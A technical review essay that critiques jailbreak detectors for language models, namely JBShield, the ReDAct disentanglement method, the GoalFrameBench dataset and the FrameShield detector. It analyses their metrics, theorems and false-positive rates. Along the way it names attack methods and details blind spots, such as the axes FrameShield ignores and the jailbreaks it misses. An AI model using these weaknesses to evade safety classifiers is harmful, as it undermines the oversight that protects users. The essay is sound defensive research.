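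JBShield's reported figures do not all fit one definition of accuracy, which makes its false-positive rate hard to work out. For PAIR on Llama-3-8B, the paper reports an accuracy of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.86, but an accuracy of 0.77 on a balanced test allows an F1 of at most 0.81. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, it reports an accuracy of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.86. These figures imply that JBShield flagged about 30% of benign prompts if accuracy has its usual meaning, or about 11% if it means the share of jailbreaks caught. Either rate would be very high for a deployed service.

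All those benign prompts came from Alpaca, and real users' prompts may be harder to classify. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found that thresholds set on curated benign prompts often flag too many real users' prompts, but it did not test JBShield.

### Dependence on the calibration examples

The number of calibration examples mattered most for PAIR. On Mistral-7B, 10 examples of each kind gave an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.18. On a balanced test, this means the detector caught about a tenth of the jailbreaks and flagged almost no benign prompts. Accuracy rose to 0.80 with 20 examples and 0.84 with 30, then fell to 0.79 with 50. For in-the-wild prompts, accuracy fell from 0.90 with 10 examples to 0.81 with 50.

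Zhang and colleagues attribute the declines for in-the-wild prompts and DrAttack to overfitting, which is surprising because more examples usually reduce overfitting. Chance differences between calibration sets may explain part of the pattern. In their notes on rerunning the experiments, Zhang and colleagues warn that results vary with the random choice of calibration prompts, though they say the overall trends remain stable. USENIX Security, which published the work, gave it a badge for reproduced results.

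A defender may not have 30 examples of a new attack, so the researchers also calibrated JBShield on one attack and tested it on another, using Mistral-7B. Accuracy exceeded 0.84 in most cases. It was above 0.90 for AutoDAN, Zulu and Base64, whichever attack was used for calibration. For Puzzler, accuracy was about 0.75 but F1 was below 0.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because Puzzler activates the toxic concept to a different degree.

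This is encouraging evidence that the detector can catch unfamiliar attacks, but the toxic direction may account for much of the transfer. It stays the same when the calibration attack changes, while the jailbreak direction, its layer and its threshold change. JBShield also still needs examples of at least one jailbreak attack. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) excluded it for that reason from their comparison in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*.

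### What the concepts contain

The words associated with each direction are the main evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest. The table lists some of the highest-scoring words at layer 24 of Mistral-7B.

| Prompts | Compared with benign prompts ("toxic") | Compared with harmful prompts ("jailbreak") |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | caution, warning, disclaimer, ethical | – |
| PAIR | caution, warning, disclaimer | yes, sure, Subject |
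| AutoDAN | character, persona, caution, disclaimer | character, persona, imagined |
| In-the-wild | understood, received | understood, Hello, received, interpreted |
| Base64 | decode, base, received, unfortunately | decode, interpretation, received |

The PAIR words support Zhang and colleagues' account, with warnings in one column and agreement in the other. For AutoDAN, "character" and "persona" appear in both columns, so the supposedly toxic concept includes the role-play. The toxic-column words for in-the-wild jailbreaks have no obvious connection with harm. These results weaken the claim that every kind of jailbreak activates the same toxic concept in the model.

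JBShield avoids part of this problem because it takes its toxic direction from plain harmful prompts. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the words associated with that direction include "warning" and "Illegal", but in Llama-2-7B they are "Sorry", "cannot" and "I", which suggest refusal. JBShield also reads the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly track refusal. So in some models the toxic score may partly measure whether the model is about to refuse.

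Zhang and colleagues also edited the activations of flagged prompts, adding the toxic direction and subtracting the jailbreak direction. This reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 61% to 2%. Without the toxic edit the rate was 12%, and without the jailbreak edit it was 13%. Both directions affect the model's behaviour, but the experiment does not establish that the toxic direction represents harm, because adding a refusal direction would also make a model refuse.

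A more direct test replaced the harmful goals in 850 AutoDAN prompts with harmless ones and kept the role-play. A detector that responds to harm should let these prompts through. JBShield wrongly flagged only 3% of them on Llama-2-7B, 7% on Llama-3-8B and 9% on Vicuna-7B, but 81% on both Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. Zhang and colleagues say that performance "slightly declined" on those two models, which greatly understates the problem. In the main test, where every role-play prompt was harmful, JBShield's accuracy on AutoDAN prompts was 0.99 for Vicuna-13B.

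JBShield did much better on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless prompts that seem toxic, with an average false-positive rate of 2%. Alarming words therefore rarely cause false positives. The failures on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B came from elaborate framing, perhaps because the AutoDAN template itself contains wording that these models associate with harm.

### Do random pairs suffice?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts in an ideal pair would differ in only one concept. They argue that such pairs are hard to obtain from varied, real-world data, and that their detection results show random pairs are sufficient. A simpler detector that compared each prompt's activation directly with the average benign and harmful activations had an average F1 of only 0.62, so the directions extracted from random pairs evidently help detection.

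But useful directions need not isolate toxicity. Averaged over all possible random pairings, the matrix that determines *v* is

*DᵀD* / *N* = *C*ₕ + *C*ᵦ + *m mᵀ*

where *C*ₕ and *C*ᵦ describe how activations vary within the harmful and benign sets, and *m* is the difference between the two averages. When *m* is large compared with the variation inside the sets, *v* points roughly along *m*, as in the difference-of-means method. Random pairing therefore keeps the consistent differences in style between AdvBench and Alpaca, as well as the difference in harm.

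The researchers could have used more closely matched pairs for the jailbreak concept. They made every jailbreak, except the in-the-wild prompts, from a harmful request, and could have paired the two. Subtracting the request's activation from the jailbreak's would have cancelled much of the goal and left mostly the framing. Isolating harm would instead require pairs with the same framing, where one prompt has a harmful goal and the other a harmless one.

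## How can goal and framing be separated inside a fixed model?

Farzam and colleagues generated pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, or share a framing but differ in goal, whereas JBShield pairs its prompts at random. They used these pairs to train ReDAct (Representation Disentanglement on Activations), a small network that splits an activation into a goal part and a framing part, while keeping the language model's weights fixed.

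Researchers call this kind of splitting disentanglement. Leakage is information about one factor that remains in the part meant for the other. Leakage matters here because FrameShield, the detector that Farzam and colleagues built on ReDAct, uses only the framing part.

### GoalFrameBench

Farzam and colleagues started with harmful prompts published by PAIR's developers and harmless ones from the JailbreakBench collection, then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write variations. To vary the goal, they gave it a prompt and a new goal and told it to keep the original framing, style and tone. To vary the framing, they gave it a goal and had it write a new scenario for that goal. They generated up to 10 variations of each kind per prompt, making up to three attempts when GPT-4.1 refused. They obtained harmless prompts with jailbreak-like framing by replacing the harmful goal with a benign one.

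This produced 5,286 prompts, including the originals. Adding each goal as a bare request, with a "null framing", brought the total to 6,269. From these, Farzam and colleagues formed 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 with the same framing. One prompt can belong to many pairs. For example, five prompts with the same goal and five different framings make ten pairs. On average, each prompt in GoalFrameBench appears in about 28 pairs of each kind, so the pairs contain much less independent information than the same number of pairs with no prompts in common.

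The labels "same goal" and "same framing" are approximate. In one same-framing pair, both prompts cast the model as a trusted advisor to a close friend. One friend wants to get a child into university by improper means, and the other runs a small business and wants questionable software. The role, tone and structure match, but most of the story changed along with the goal. Prompts with different framings can also overlap. Two versions of the exam-cheating request, one set in a film script and the other in a cyberpunk story, end with nearly the same disclaimer.

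GPT-4.1's instructions may also have made veiled wording more common in the harmful prompts than in the benign ones. GPT-4.1 had to make the new goal explicit when changing the goal, but avoid stating the goal outright when changing the framing. The benign prompts came from replacing goals. A detector could therefore use vagueness as a sign of a jailbreak.

Farzam and colleagues did not release the full dataset with their preprint, so outsiders can't check how common these problems are. The pair counts also need explanation. If the 983 bare requests all have different goals and share the null framing, they alone would form about 480,000 same-framing pairs, over five times the reported total. The researchers must have left most of these out or counted them differently.

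### Why the method needs pairs

Disentanglement has no unique solution if a method sees only unlabelled data and makes no further assumptions. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved this for data produced by independent factors.

A case with two factors shows why. Suppose *x* and *y* are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Define

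*p* = (*x* + *y*) / √2 and *q* = (*x* − *y*) / √2

These new variables are also independent and standard normal, and *x* and *y* can be calculated from them. A model based on *p* and *q* can therefore produce exactly the same data as one based on *x* and *y*. But a change in *x* alone changes both *p* and *q*, so each of them mixes the original factors. We cannot tell from the data which description is right. The theorem extends this to other distributions and shows that there are infinitely many such mixtures.

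Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six disentanglement methods. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to tell, without labels, which models had separated the factors well.

Pairs remove much of the ambiguity, because a part meant to carry only *x* should be the same for two items that share *x* but differ in *y*. Of *x* and *p*, only *x* passes this test. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) developed this idea for altered copies of the same item, which share content but differ in style. ReDAct uses same-goal pairs for the goal part and same-framing pairs for the framing part. Farzam and colleagues call the training self-supervised, but it still relies on knowing which prompts share a goal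 or a framing.

### Two heads and a decoder

ReDAct contains two encoder heads and a decoder, each a two-layer neural network. Both heads receive the same activation *h*. One produces the goal part, *u*, and the other the framing part, *v*. The decoder takes *u* and *v* together and outputs a reconstruction of *h*.

Farzam and colleagues trained a separate ReDAct for each layer of the language model. They considered averaging the activations over a prompt, but instead split each token's activation because the results were easier to interpret and more useful for later tasks. Training took about four hours per layer for Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 processor, or about 128 hours for all 32 layers.

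The total training loss, which ReDAct learns to reduce, is

*L* = *L*(goal) + *L*(framing) + 0.5 *L*(orthogonality) + *L*(reconstruction)

The first two terms are contrastive losses, which make the parts similar when prompts share the relevant factor and dissimilar when they don't. Farzam and colleagues use a standard version called InfoNCE. For one prompt, the goal loss is

ℓ = −log [exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) / (exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) + Σ exp(*s*⁻/*τ*))]

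Here *s*⁺ is the inner product of the prompt's goal part with that of its same-goal partner. Each *s*⁻ is the inner product with the goal part of another prompt in the batch that has a different goal, known as a negative. The temperature *τ*, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss depends on differences in similarity. The framing loss works the same way with same-framing pairs. Dividing through by the first exponential gives a simpler form:

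ℓ = log [1 + Σ exp((*s*⁻ − *s*⁺)/*τ*)]

Suppose the same-goal partner has a similarity of 0.8 and there is one negative. If the negative's similarity is 0.2, the exponential is exp(−6) and the loss is about 0.0025. If its similarity is 0.75, the exponential is exp(−0.5) and the loss is about 0.47, nearly 200 times as large. Training therefore concentrates on negatives that the head rates almost as similar as the same-goal partner.

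This also means that some framing can remain in the goal part without raising the loss much. For example, if leftover framing lowers the partner's similarity from 1 to 0.8, and a negative has a similarity of 0.2, the loss rises only from about 0.0003 to 0.0025.

A negative with the same framing but a different goal would push the goal head harder to remove framing, because any framing left in its output would make the two prompts look alike. But such negatives are probably rare. Farzam and colleagues used batches of eight pairs and added up the gradients from eight batches before each update. Adding gradients doesn't increase the number of comparisons within a batch, so each prompt has at most seven negatives, and if the batches are random, few of those will share its framing.

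The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between *h* and the decoder's output:

*L*(reconstruction) = average of ‖decoder(*u*, *v*) − *h*‖²

ReDAct's reconstruction loss stops the heads from discarding information that the contrastive losses don't need. Farzam and colleagues assume for simplicity that goal and framing account for everything in a prompt. But activations also reflect properties such as length and language, and the reconstruction loss rewards ReDAct for keeping these somewhere in the two parts. The framing part may therefore include more than framing, even if it contains nothing about the goal.

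### Orthogonality and leakage

The remaining term penalises alignment between the two parts:

*L*(orthogonality) = average of (*u* · *v*)²

The quantity that Farzam and colleagues treat as a measure of leakage is zero when the goal and framing parts of every prompt are at right angles. Parts at right angles can still carry the same information. For example, let *g* be a number that identifies the goal, and suppose the goal part is (*g*, 0) and the framing part is (0, *g*). Their inner product is zero, yet the goal can be read exactly from either part.

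The penalty can also be large when there is no leakage. If both parts were always (1, 0), their inner product would be 1, even though neither part would contain any information.

The problem arises because the two heads have no shared set of axes. Suppose the goal part and the framing part both start as (*g*, 0), where *g* encodes the goal, and ReDAct rotates every framing part by 90 degrees to give (0, *g*). The orthogonality loss drops to zero, but the framing part still contains the same information about the goal. The contrastive loss stays the same because rotation preserves the similarities between framing parts. Reconstruction doesn't suffer because the decoder can undo the rotation in its first layer.

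Farzam and colleagues also tried to reduce leakage more directly, using an adversarial classifier with gradient reversal. The classifier learns to predict the unwanted factor from one part, and the head learns to make the classifier fail. They gave this extra loss a weight of 1 but do not report results with and without it.

Farzam and colleagues do not aim for zero leakage between goal and framing. They argue that the two can't be combined freely, because many combinations would produce an incoherent prompt. This is a good reason to expect some overlap in information. If a framing only makes sense with financial goals, for example, even a perfect description of that framing will reveal something about the goal. They also conclude from this that the two parts can never be perfectly orthogonal, but that doesn't follow, because the vectors (*g*, 0) and (0, *g*) are orthogonal even though each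 determines the other.

### What the theorems guarantee

Farzam and colleagues support the method with several mathematical results. The first is that the prompt pairs are a sufficient statistic for how often each goal and framing occurs in the dataset, so they preserve all the information in the data about those frequencies.

The proof treats each prompt as a point and draws a line between prompts that share a goal but differ in framing. If three prompts have one goal and two have another, the lines connect them into one group of three and one group of two. The group sizes give the number of prompts for each goal, but they don't identify the goals. The same procedure works for framings. The result requires a finite number of goals and framings, each of which must appear in at least one suitable pair. It does not cover activations, so it cannot show that ReDAct will find either factor in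 a language model.

A related result shows that, with 100 equally common goals and 100 equally common framings, about 760 randomly drawn prompts are enough to include every goal and every framing at least once with a probability of at least 90%. GoalFrameBench did not depend on this result, because the researchers deliberately generated variations for each goal and framing.

The second main result, on sufficiency, does concern the output of ReDAct. With infinite data and a temperature approaching zero, it states that the best possible solution satisfies

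*I*(goal; *u*) = *H*(goal)

where *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about the goal, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing *u* reduces that uncertainty. The equation means that the goal part identifies the goal exactly. An equivalent equation holds for framing.

This requires the activation itself to identify the goal, an assumption the proposition does not state. ReDAct can only rearrange the information in the activations, so if a disguise keeps the harmful goal out of them, as Chua and colleagues' results suggest happens with requests written as code, no head can recover it.

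The result also doesn't keep framing out of the goal part, or the goal out of the framing part. Suppose the goal part has a large component for the goal and a small one for the framing, so that similarity is at least 0.9 between prompts with the same goal and at most 0.1 between prompts with different goals. Because same-goal prompts are always more similar, the contrastive loss approaches zero as the temperature does. The framing part can have the reverse mixture on separate axes, which makes the orthogonality loss zero and allows perfect reconstruction. All the terms in the main loss then reach or approach their minimum, even though each part contains information about both factors.

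In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) proved a stronger result for a similar method that separates the content of a text from its style. Their content loss is the squared distance between the content parts of two texts with the same content, so it reaches zero only if those parts are identical, and even a small style component would make it positive. They showed that when the content, style and reconstruction losses are all zero, the content part depends only on content and the style part only on style. The proof assumes that content and style are independent. Farzam and colleagues' point about incoherent combinations suggests that this is untrue of jailbreaks. Wibisono and Wang acknowledge that the losses will not reach zero in practice.

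Farzam and colleagues' final result is a bound on the orthogonality loss. All the terms in the main loss are zero or positive, so the weighted orthogonality loss can't exceed the total:

*L*(orthogonality) ≤ *L* / 0.5

A total loss of 0.4, for example, would limit the orthogonality loss to 0.8. If the parts have length 1, their squared inner product can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is informative only when the total loss is below 0.5. Even then, it limits only the alignment between the parts, and is weak evidence of how much goal information the framing part contains.

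### How well ReDAct separates them

Farzam and colleagues measured separation with eta squared (*η*²), the share of the variation in a quantity that is explained by differences between group averages:

*η*² = variation between groups / total variation

Suppose one number in the framing part is 1 and 3 for two prompts that share a goal, and 5 and 7 for two prompts that share a different goal. The four values average 4, and their squared differences from 4 add up to 20. If we replace each value with the average for its goal (2 or 6), the squared differences from 4 add up to 16. The goal therefore explains 16/20, or 0.8, of the variation.

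Ideally, the goal should explain much of the variation in the goal part and little in the framing part, with the reverse for framing. The paper's two tables give these values:

| Model | Goal part, explained by goal | Goal part, explained by framing | Framing part, explained by framing | Framing part, explained by goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
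| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B, main text | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B, appendix | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The goal part is reasonably selective in most models. On Llama-3-8B, the goal explains 0.37 of its variation and framing explains 0.18. The framing part is much less selective. On the same model, framing explains 0.22 of its variation and the goal explains 0.18. The gap between the two is only 0.02 on Qwen2-0.5B and below 0.1 on every model. This is a problem for a detector that is supposed to use framing alone.

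The two sets of figures for Mistral-7B conflict. The main text shows a pattern similar to the other models', but the appendix shows almost no separation, and the goal explains slightly more of the framing part than framing does. Farzam and colleagues nevertheless write that each part is consistently better explained by its own factor. They don't explain the conflict, but they mention that ReDAct had trouble converging on some layers of Mistral and Llama-3, so the figures might come from different layers or training runs.

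The values are also hard to interpret without a chance level for comparison, because *η*² is well above zero even for random numbers when a factor has many possible values. With *k* groups and *n* independent, normally distributed observations, its expected value is (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). If GoalFrameBench has 983 different goals and the researchers used all 6,269 prompts, random numbers would give about 0.16 for the goal. In that case, the apparent leakage of 0.18 to 0.20 in most framing parts might be mostly chance. The chance level for framing depends on the number of framings, and 0.22 might not be far above it. Farzam and colleagues say that training reduced leakage compared with a randomly initialised ReDAct, but they don't give *η*² for the untrained version or for shuffled labels.

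A low *η*² wouldn't rule out leakage either, because it reflects only differences in averages. If a number is always −1 or 1 for one goal and −3 or 3 for another, both averages can be zero, which makes *η*² zero even though the size of the number reveals the goal. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a follow-up to the work of Locatello and colleagues, found that disentanglement metrics do not always agree, which is another reason not to rely on just one.

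A stricter test would train a probe to identify the goal from the framing part. Wibisono and Wang used this approach on short reviews that praised or criticised a food or drink. They first tested two published style encoders, whose output should reveal little about a text's subject, but probes could still tell food from drink with 96% and 97% accuracy. With their own method, a probe on the style part identified the subject only 52% of the time, close to chance, while one on the content part was always correct. The reviews followed a simple template, so separating their style from their content is far easier than separating a jailbreak's goal from its story. Farzam and colleagues do not report a similar test for ReDAct.

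### Differences between layers

Farzam and colleagues also compared ReDAct's results across the second half of each model's layers. In Llama-2-7B, the goal part's association with the goal peaked at a different layer from the framing part's association with framing. In the main text, they interpret this as a sign that language models process the two factors through distinct pathways. ReDAct also converged faster on layers near the output than on early ones, which might mean that goal and framing become easier to separate as the model processes a prompt.

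The appendix, however, calls the explanations speculative and leaves a rigorous investigation to future research. One reason for caution is that each layer had its own ReDAct, trained for the same three passes through the data. A layer with a low *η*² might contain little information about a factor, or its ReDAct might have learned less from it. The convergence problems on Mistral and Llama-3 make the second explanation plausible for at least some layers. Peaks at different layers also don't establish separate pathways, because a single process could make one kind of information prominent before the other.

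### Other attempts to separate intent from style

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, trained a probe to preserve the intent of a request and ignore its style, meaning the text around the request, such as an answer that begins "Sure, here is". They gave the probe several versions of each harmful request, some followed by a compliant opening, an optimised suffix or the first part of a harmful answer. One term in the loss makes the probe's outputs similar for versions of the same request, and another spreads the outputs for different requests apart so that the probe can't give them all the same output.

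They proved that a perfect solution would recover the intent and discard the style. The proof assumes that the training examples link all the styles and that style is independent of intent. Zhou and colleagues say their data meet the independence condition by design, because compliant openings occur with both harmful and harmless requests. But the only harmless examples in their description of the training data are plain requests and the beginnings of ordinary answers to them. The description also pairs the optimised suffixes only with harmful requests, so a suffix would always indicate a harmful request. GoalFrameBench is better designed in this respect, because it includes harmless goals in jailbreak-like framing.

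An experiment on Llama-2-7B motivated Zhou and colleagues' work. A linear probe trained at the end of the request distinguished 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones with over 98% accuracy. When they forced the answer to start with "Sure, here is", the same probe's accuracy fell to about chance. They conclude that the style of the opening overwrites the intent. A simpler explanation is that the activations moved, so the probe's original boundary no longer separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Their method supports this explanation because it trains a new probe to recover intent from those later activations, which would be impossible if the information were gone.

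They then used the new probe to fine-tune language models, so this is a different kind of defence from ReDAct. On Llama-3.1-8B, attacks that force a compliant opening succeeded 51% of the time after standard supervised fine-tuning and 0% of the time after fine-tuning with the probe. For PAIR, the success rate fell from 29% to 17%. The training examples included compliant openings but no rewording like PAIR's, which may explain the smaller improvement.

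The choice of examples also determines what a method learns to treat as style. Wibisono and Wang had a language model rewrite each of 20,000 news headlines twice, once keeping the content and once keeping the style. To keep the style, the model was told to preserve the grammatical structure. The style part mostly captured grammar, and transferring it to other headlines often produced nonsense. GPT-4.1 received broader instructions for GoalFrameBench, but it was also told to keep a prompt's length and structure roughly the same when changing the goal. ReDAct's framing part may therefore capture length and structure more than the roles and justifications that make a jailbreak work.

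Another theoretical approach may suit jailbreaks better, because it doesn't require goals and framings to be independent. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) assumes that small changes in content and small changes in style move the data in perpendicular directions. It proves that the two factors can be separated under this condition, given data from several domains. Unlike ReDAct's penalty, this condition concerns how each factor affects the data, so rotating the output of one head would not satisfy it. The experiments used images and controlled data, and it is unclear whether goal and framing affect a language model's activations in this way.

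Evidence on how language models represent intent and style is mixed. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested whether a linear probe could identify what kind of response a user wanted, such as a blunt evaluation. The experiment used 120 messages to Qwen2.5-3B. The probe identified the intent in phrasings absent from its training data, and scored well above a baseline that used only the words. The paper also compared the probe with one trained on shuffled labels, a control that ReDAct's *η*² results lack. However, the people writing these messages were not trying to hide their intent.

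Other results suggest that some models mix the factors more than others. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) studied the main ways activations varied across repeated answers to the same prompt. In a DeepSeek model, changes in style were closely tied to changes in structure and syntax. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examined the prompt's language, which can also change while the request stays the same. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, where safety signals were strongest, features that detect harm overlapped unusually strongly with those that identify the language. Gemma's safety signals did not show this pattern. A method that separates harm from presentation in one model family may therefore need different layers, or may work less well, in another.

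## Can unusual framing alone give a jailbreak away?

FrameShield, the anomaly detector that Farzam and colleagues built on ReDAct, scores how far the framing part of a prompt's activation lies from those of a reference set of benign prompts. The researchers assume that "benign prompts present the goal differently than jailbreak prompts", so a jailbreak should stand out by its framing, whatever its goal.

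Detecting jailbreaks by unusual framing alone would have a practical advantage over JBShield, which needs examples of at least one jailbreak attack. FrameShield's reference set contains only benign prompts, although ReDAct itself learns from harmful prompts too.

### Scoring a prompt

Farzam and colleagues take about 1,200 benign prompts from GoalFrameBench and use ReDAct to compute a framing vector for each. They then average these vectors and find a set of perpendicular axes, ordered by how much the benign prompts vary along them.

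For a new prompt, FrameShield subtracts the benign average from the framing part and measures the difference along each axis. It then divides each measurement by the standard deviation of the benign prompts along that axis, a step called whitening. A whitened value of 2 means two standard deviations from the benign average, on any axis.

FrameShield then drops the leading axes, which together account for 80% of the benign variance, and adds up the squares of the remaining whitened values:

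*s* = *z*²ᵣ₊₁ + *z*²ᵣ₊₂ + … + *z*²_d

Here *d* is the number of axes and *r* is the number dropped. If the framing parts of benign prompts are roughly normally distributed, *s* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with *d* − *r* degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of *d* − *r* squared, independent standard normal variables. FrameShield flags any prompt that scores above the 95th percentile, so it should flag about 5% of benign prompts.

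Suppose three axes have benign variances of 16, 3 and 1. The first accounts for 80% of the variance (16/20), so FrameShield drops it. The threshold for the remaining two is 5.99. The table compares two prompts that deviate from the benign average in different ways.

| Difference from the benign average | After whitening | FrameShield score | Score with all three axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3.46, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | 8 | 9 |
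| (12, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 9 |

FrameShield flags the first prompt but misses the second, which would score 0 no matter how far it moved along the first axis. The last column is the squared Mahalanobis distance, a standard anomaly score. It would flag both prompts, because both exceed its threshold of 7.81 for three axes.

Two papers give some support for looking at the axes with little variance. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), a classifier reached 94.1% accuracy using only the nine axes with the most variance, and 20.5% using only the other 503. Although the low-variance axes were of little use for classification, unusual inputs varied more along them than normal inputs did. *MaRS* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with unusual inputs deviating 1.64 times as much, relative to normal variation, along low-variance axes as along high-variance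 ones. But both papers explain why the Mahalanobis distance is effective, and that distance uses every axis. Whitening already gives more weight to small deviations along low-variance axes, so these findings do not justify ignoring the high-variance axes.

It is unclear what those main axes represent in FrameShield. The benign prompts include film scripts, novels and documentary dramas, so they may well differ most in genre and role. In that case, FrameShield would discard much of what people usually mean by framing and score only subtler features.

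The score also doesn't depend on the direction of a deviation. Whitened values of (1, −2, −2) and (1, 2, 2) both give a score of 8. An innocent user who asks in an unusual way can therefore score as high as an attacker.

### Choosing a layer

Farzam and colleagues tested two versions of FrameShield. FrameShield-Last uses the model's final layer, which they chose because it inherits information from all the earlier layers. FrameShield-Crit uses a critical layer, as JBShield does.

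To find the critical layer, the researchers score 125 benign and 125 harmful prompts at every layer in the second half of the model. They measure how well each layer separates the two groups with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. If benign prompts average 200 and harmful ones 260 at one layer, with a standard deviation of 30, *d* is 2. Another layer with averages of 210 and 230 and a standard deviation of 20 has a *d* of 1, so the layer with a *d* of 2 would be the better choice.

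FrameShield-Crit therefore needs labelled harmful prompts after all. The procedure also favours separation whatever its cause. If more information about the goal leaks into the framing part at one layer than at others, the procedure may well select that layer.

### Results on GoalFrameBench

The main test compared both versions with JBShield on GoalFrameBench. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit |
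|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
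| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.87 |

FrameShield-Crit has higher accuracy than JBShield on every model, averaging 0.81 against 0.67. The gap ranges from 0.01 on Llama-3-8B to 0.28 on Qwen2.5-7B. But JBShield has a higher F1 score on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

FrameShield had an advantage in this comparison because Farzam and colleagues trained ReDAct on tens of thousands of pairs from GoalFrameBench and took the benign reference prompts from the same dataset, while JBShield's standard calibration uses only 30 prompts of each kind.

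### What accuracy and F1 hide

Accuracy and F1 do not directly show how many innocent prompts a detector flags, but together they can reveal it. On a test with equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign prompts, an accuracy of *A* and an F1 of *F* imply

share of jailbreaks caught = *F*(1 − *A*) / (1 − *F*)

share of benign prompts flagged = share of jailbreaks caught + 1 − 2*A*

For FrameShield-Last on Llama-2-7B, *A* is 0.58 and *F* is 0.70. The share of jailbreaks caught is therefore 0.70 × 0.42 / 0.30, or 98%, and the share of benign prompts flagged is 0.98 + 1 − 1.16, or 82%. The F1 of 0.70 looks respectable only because F1 doesn't count the benign prompts that a detector correctly lets through. A detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.67 on this test.

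The calculation depends on the test having about as many jailbreaks as benign prompts, and the scores suggest that it did. If all eight models were tested on the same mix of prompts, the results for both versions of FrameShield are possible only if jailbreaks made up about 47% to 52% of the prompts. The next table applies the formulas to every model. Each cell gives the share of jailbreaks caught, then the share of benign prompts flagged. These percentages could be off by about five points because the published scores have only two decimal places.

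| Model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75% / 25% | 68% / 4% | 53% / 1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86% / 40% | 98% / 82% | 75% / 15% |
| Vicuna-7B | 68% / 48% | 99% / 65% | 71% / 9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 75% / 49% | 90% / 38% | 87% / 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 87% / 45% | 60% / 2% | 53% / 1% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 67% / 49% | 97% / 65% | 48% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% / 40% | 67% / 9% | 90% / 3% |
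| Qwen3-4B | 85% / 45% | 72% / 20% | 79% / 2% |

FrameShield-Crit is more accurate than JBShield largely because it raises far fewer false alarms, which it does on every model. That matters a great deal on a dataset like GoalFrameBench, where most benign prompts have elaborate framing. But FrameShield-Crit catches fewer jailbreaks than JBShield on five of the eight models, and on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-0.5B it misses about half the jailbreaks.

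The threshold should also flag only about 5% of benign prompts, but for FrameShield-Last the implied rate is 20% or more on five models. One possible cause is the small reference set. Axes and variances estimated from 1,200 prompts fit those prompts too closely, so new benign prompts get higher scores. If 200 axes remain after FrameShield drops the main ones, a new benign prompt would score about 240 on average, compared with about 200 for the reference prompts. The chi-squared threshold would be 234, so FrameShield would flag more than half of new benign prompts even if their framing parts were exactly normally distributed.

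Farzam and colleagues mention that anomaly detection becomes harder as the framing gets longer. But the size of the reference set can't be the whole explanation, because the implied rates for FrameShield-Last on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B are below 5%.

### Results on the original jailbreaks

Farzam and colleagues also tested FrameShield on the jailbreaks from PAIR's developers that had served as seeds for GoalFrameBench. This time they compared it with JBShield, Llama Guard, self-examination and GradSafe. In self-examination, a language model judges whether content is harmful. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known unsafe prompts. Gradients describe how a model's weights would have to change to make a given answer more likely. The table again gives accuracy, then F1.

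| Model | Llama Guard | Self-examination | GradSafe | JBShield | FrameShield-Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.16 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.96 / 0.86 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.53 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.95 / 0.85 |
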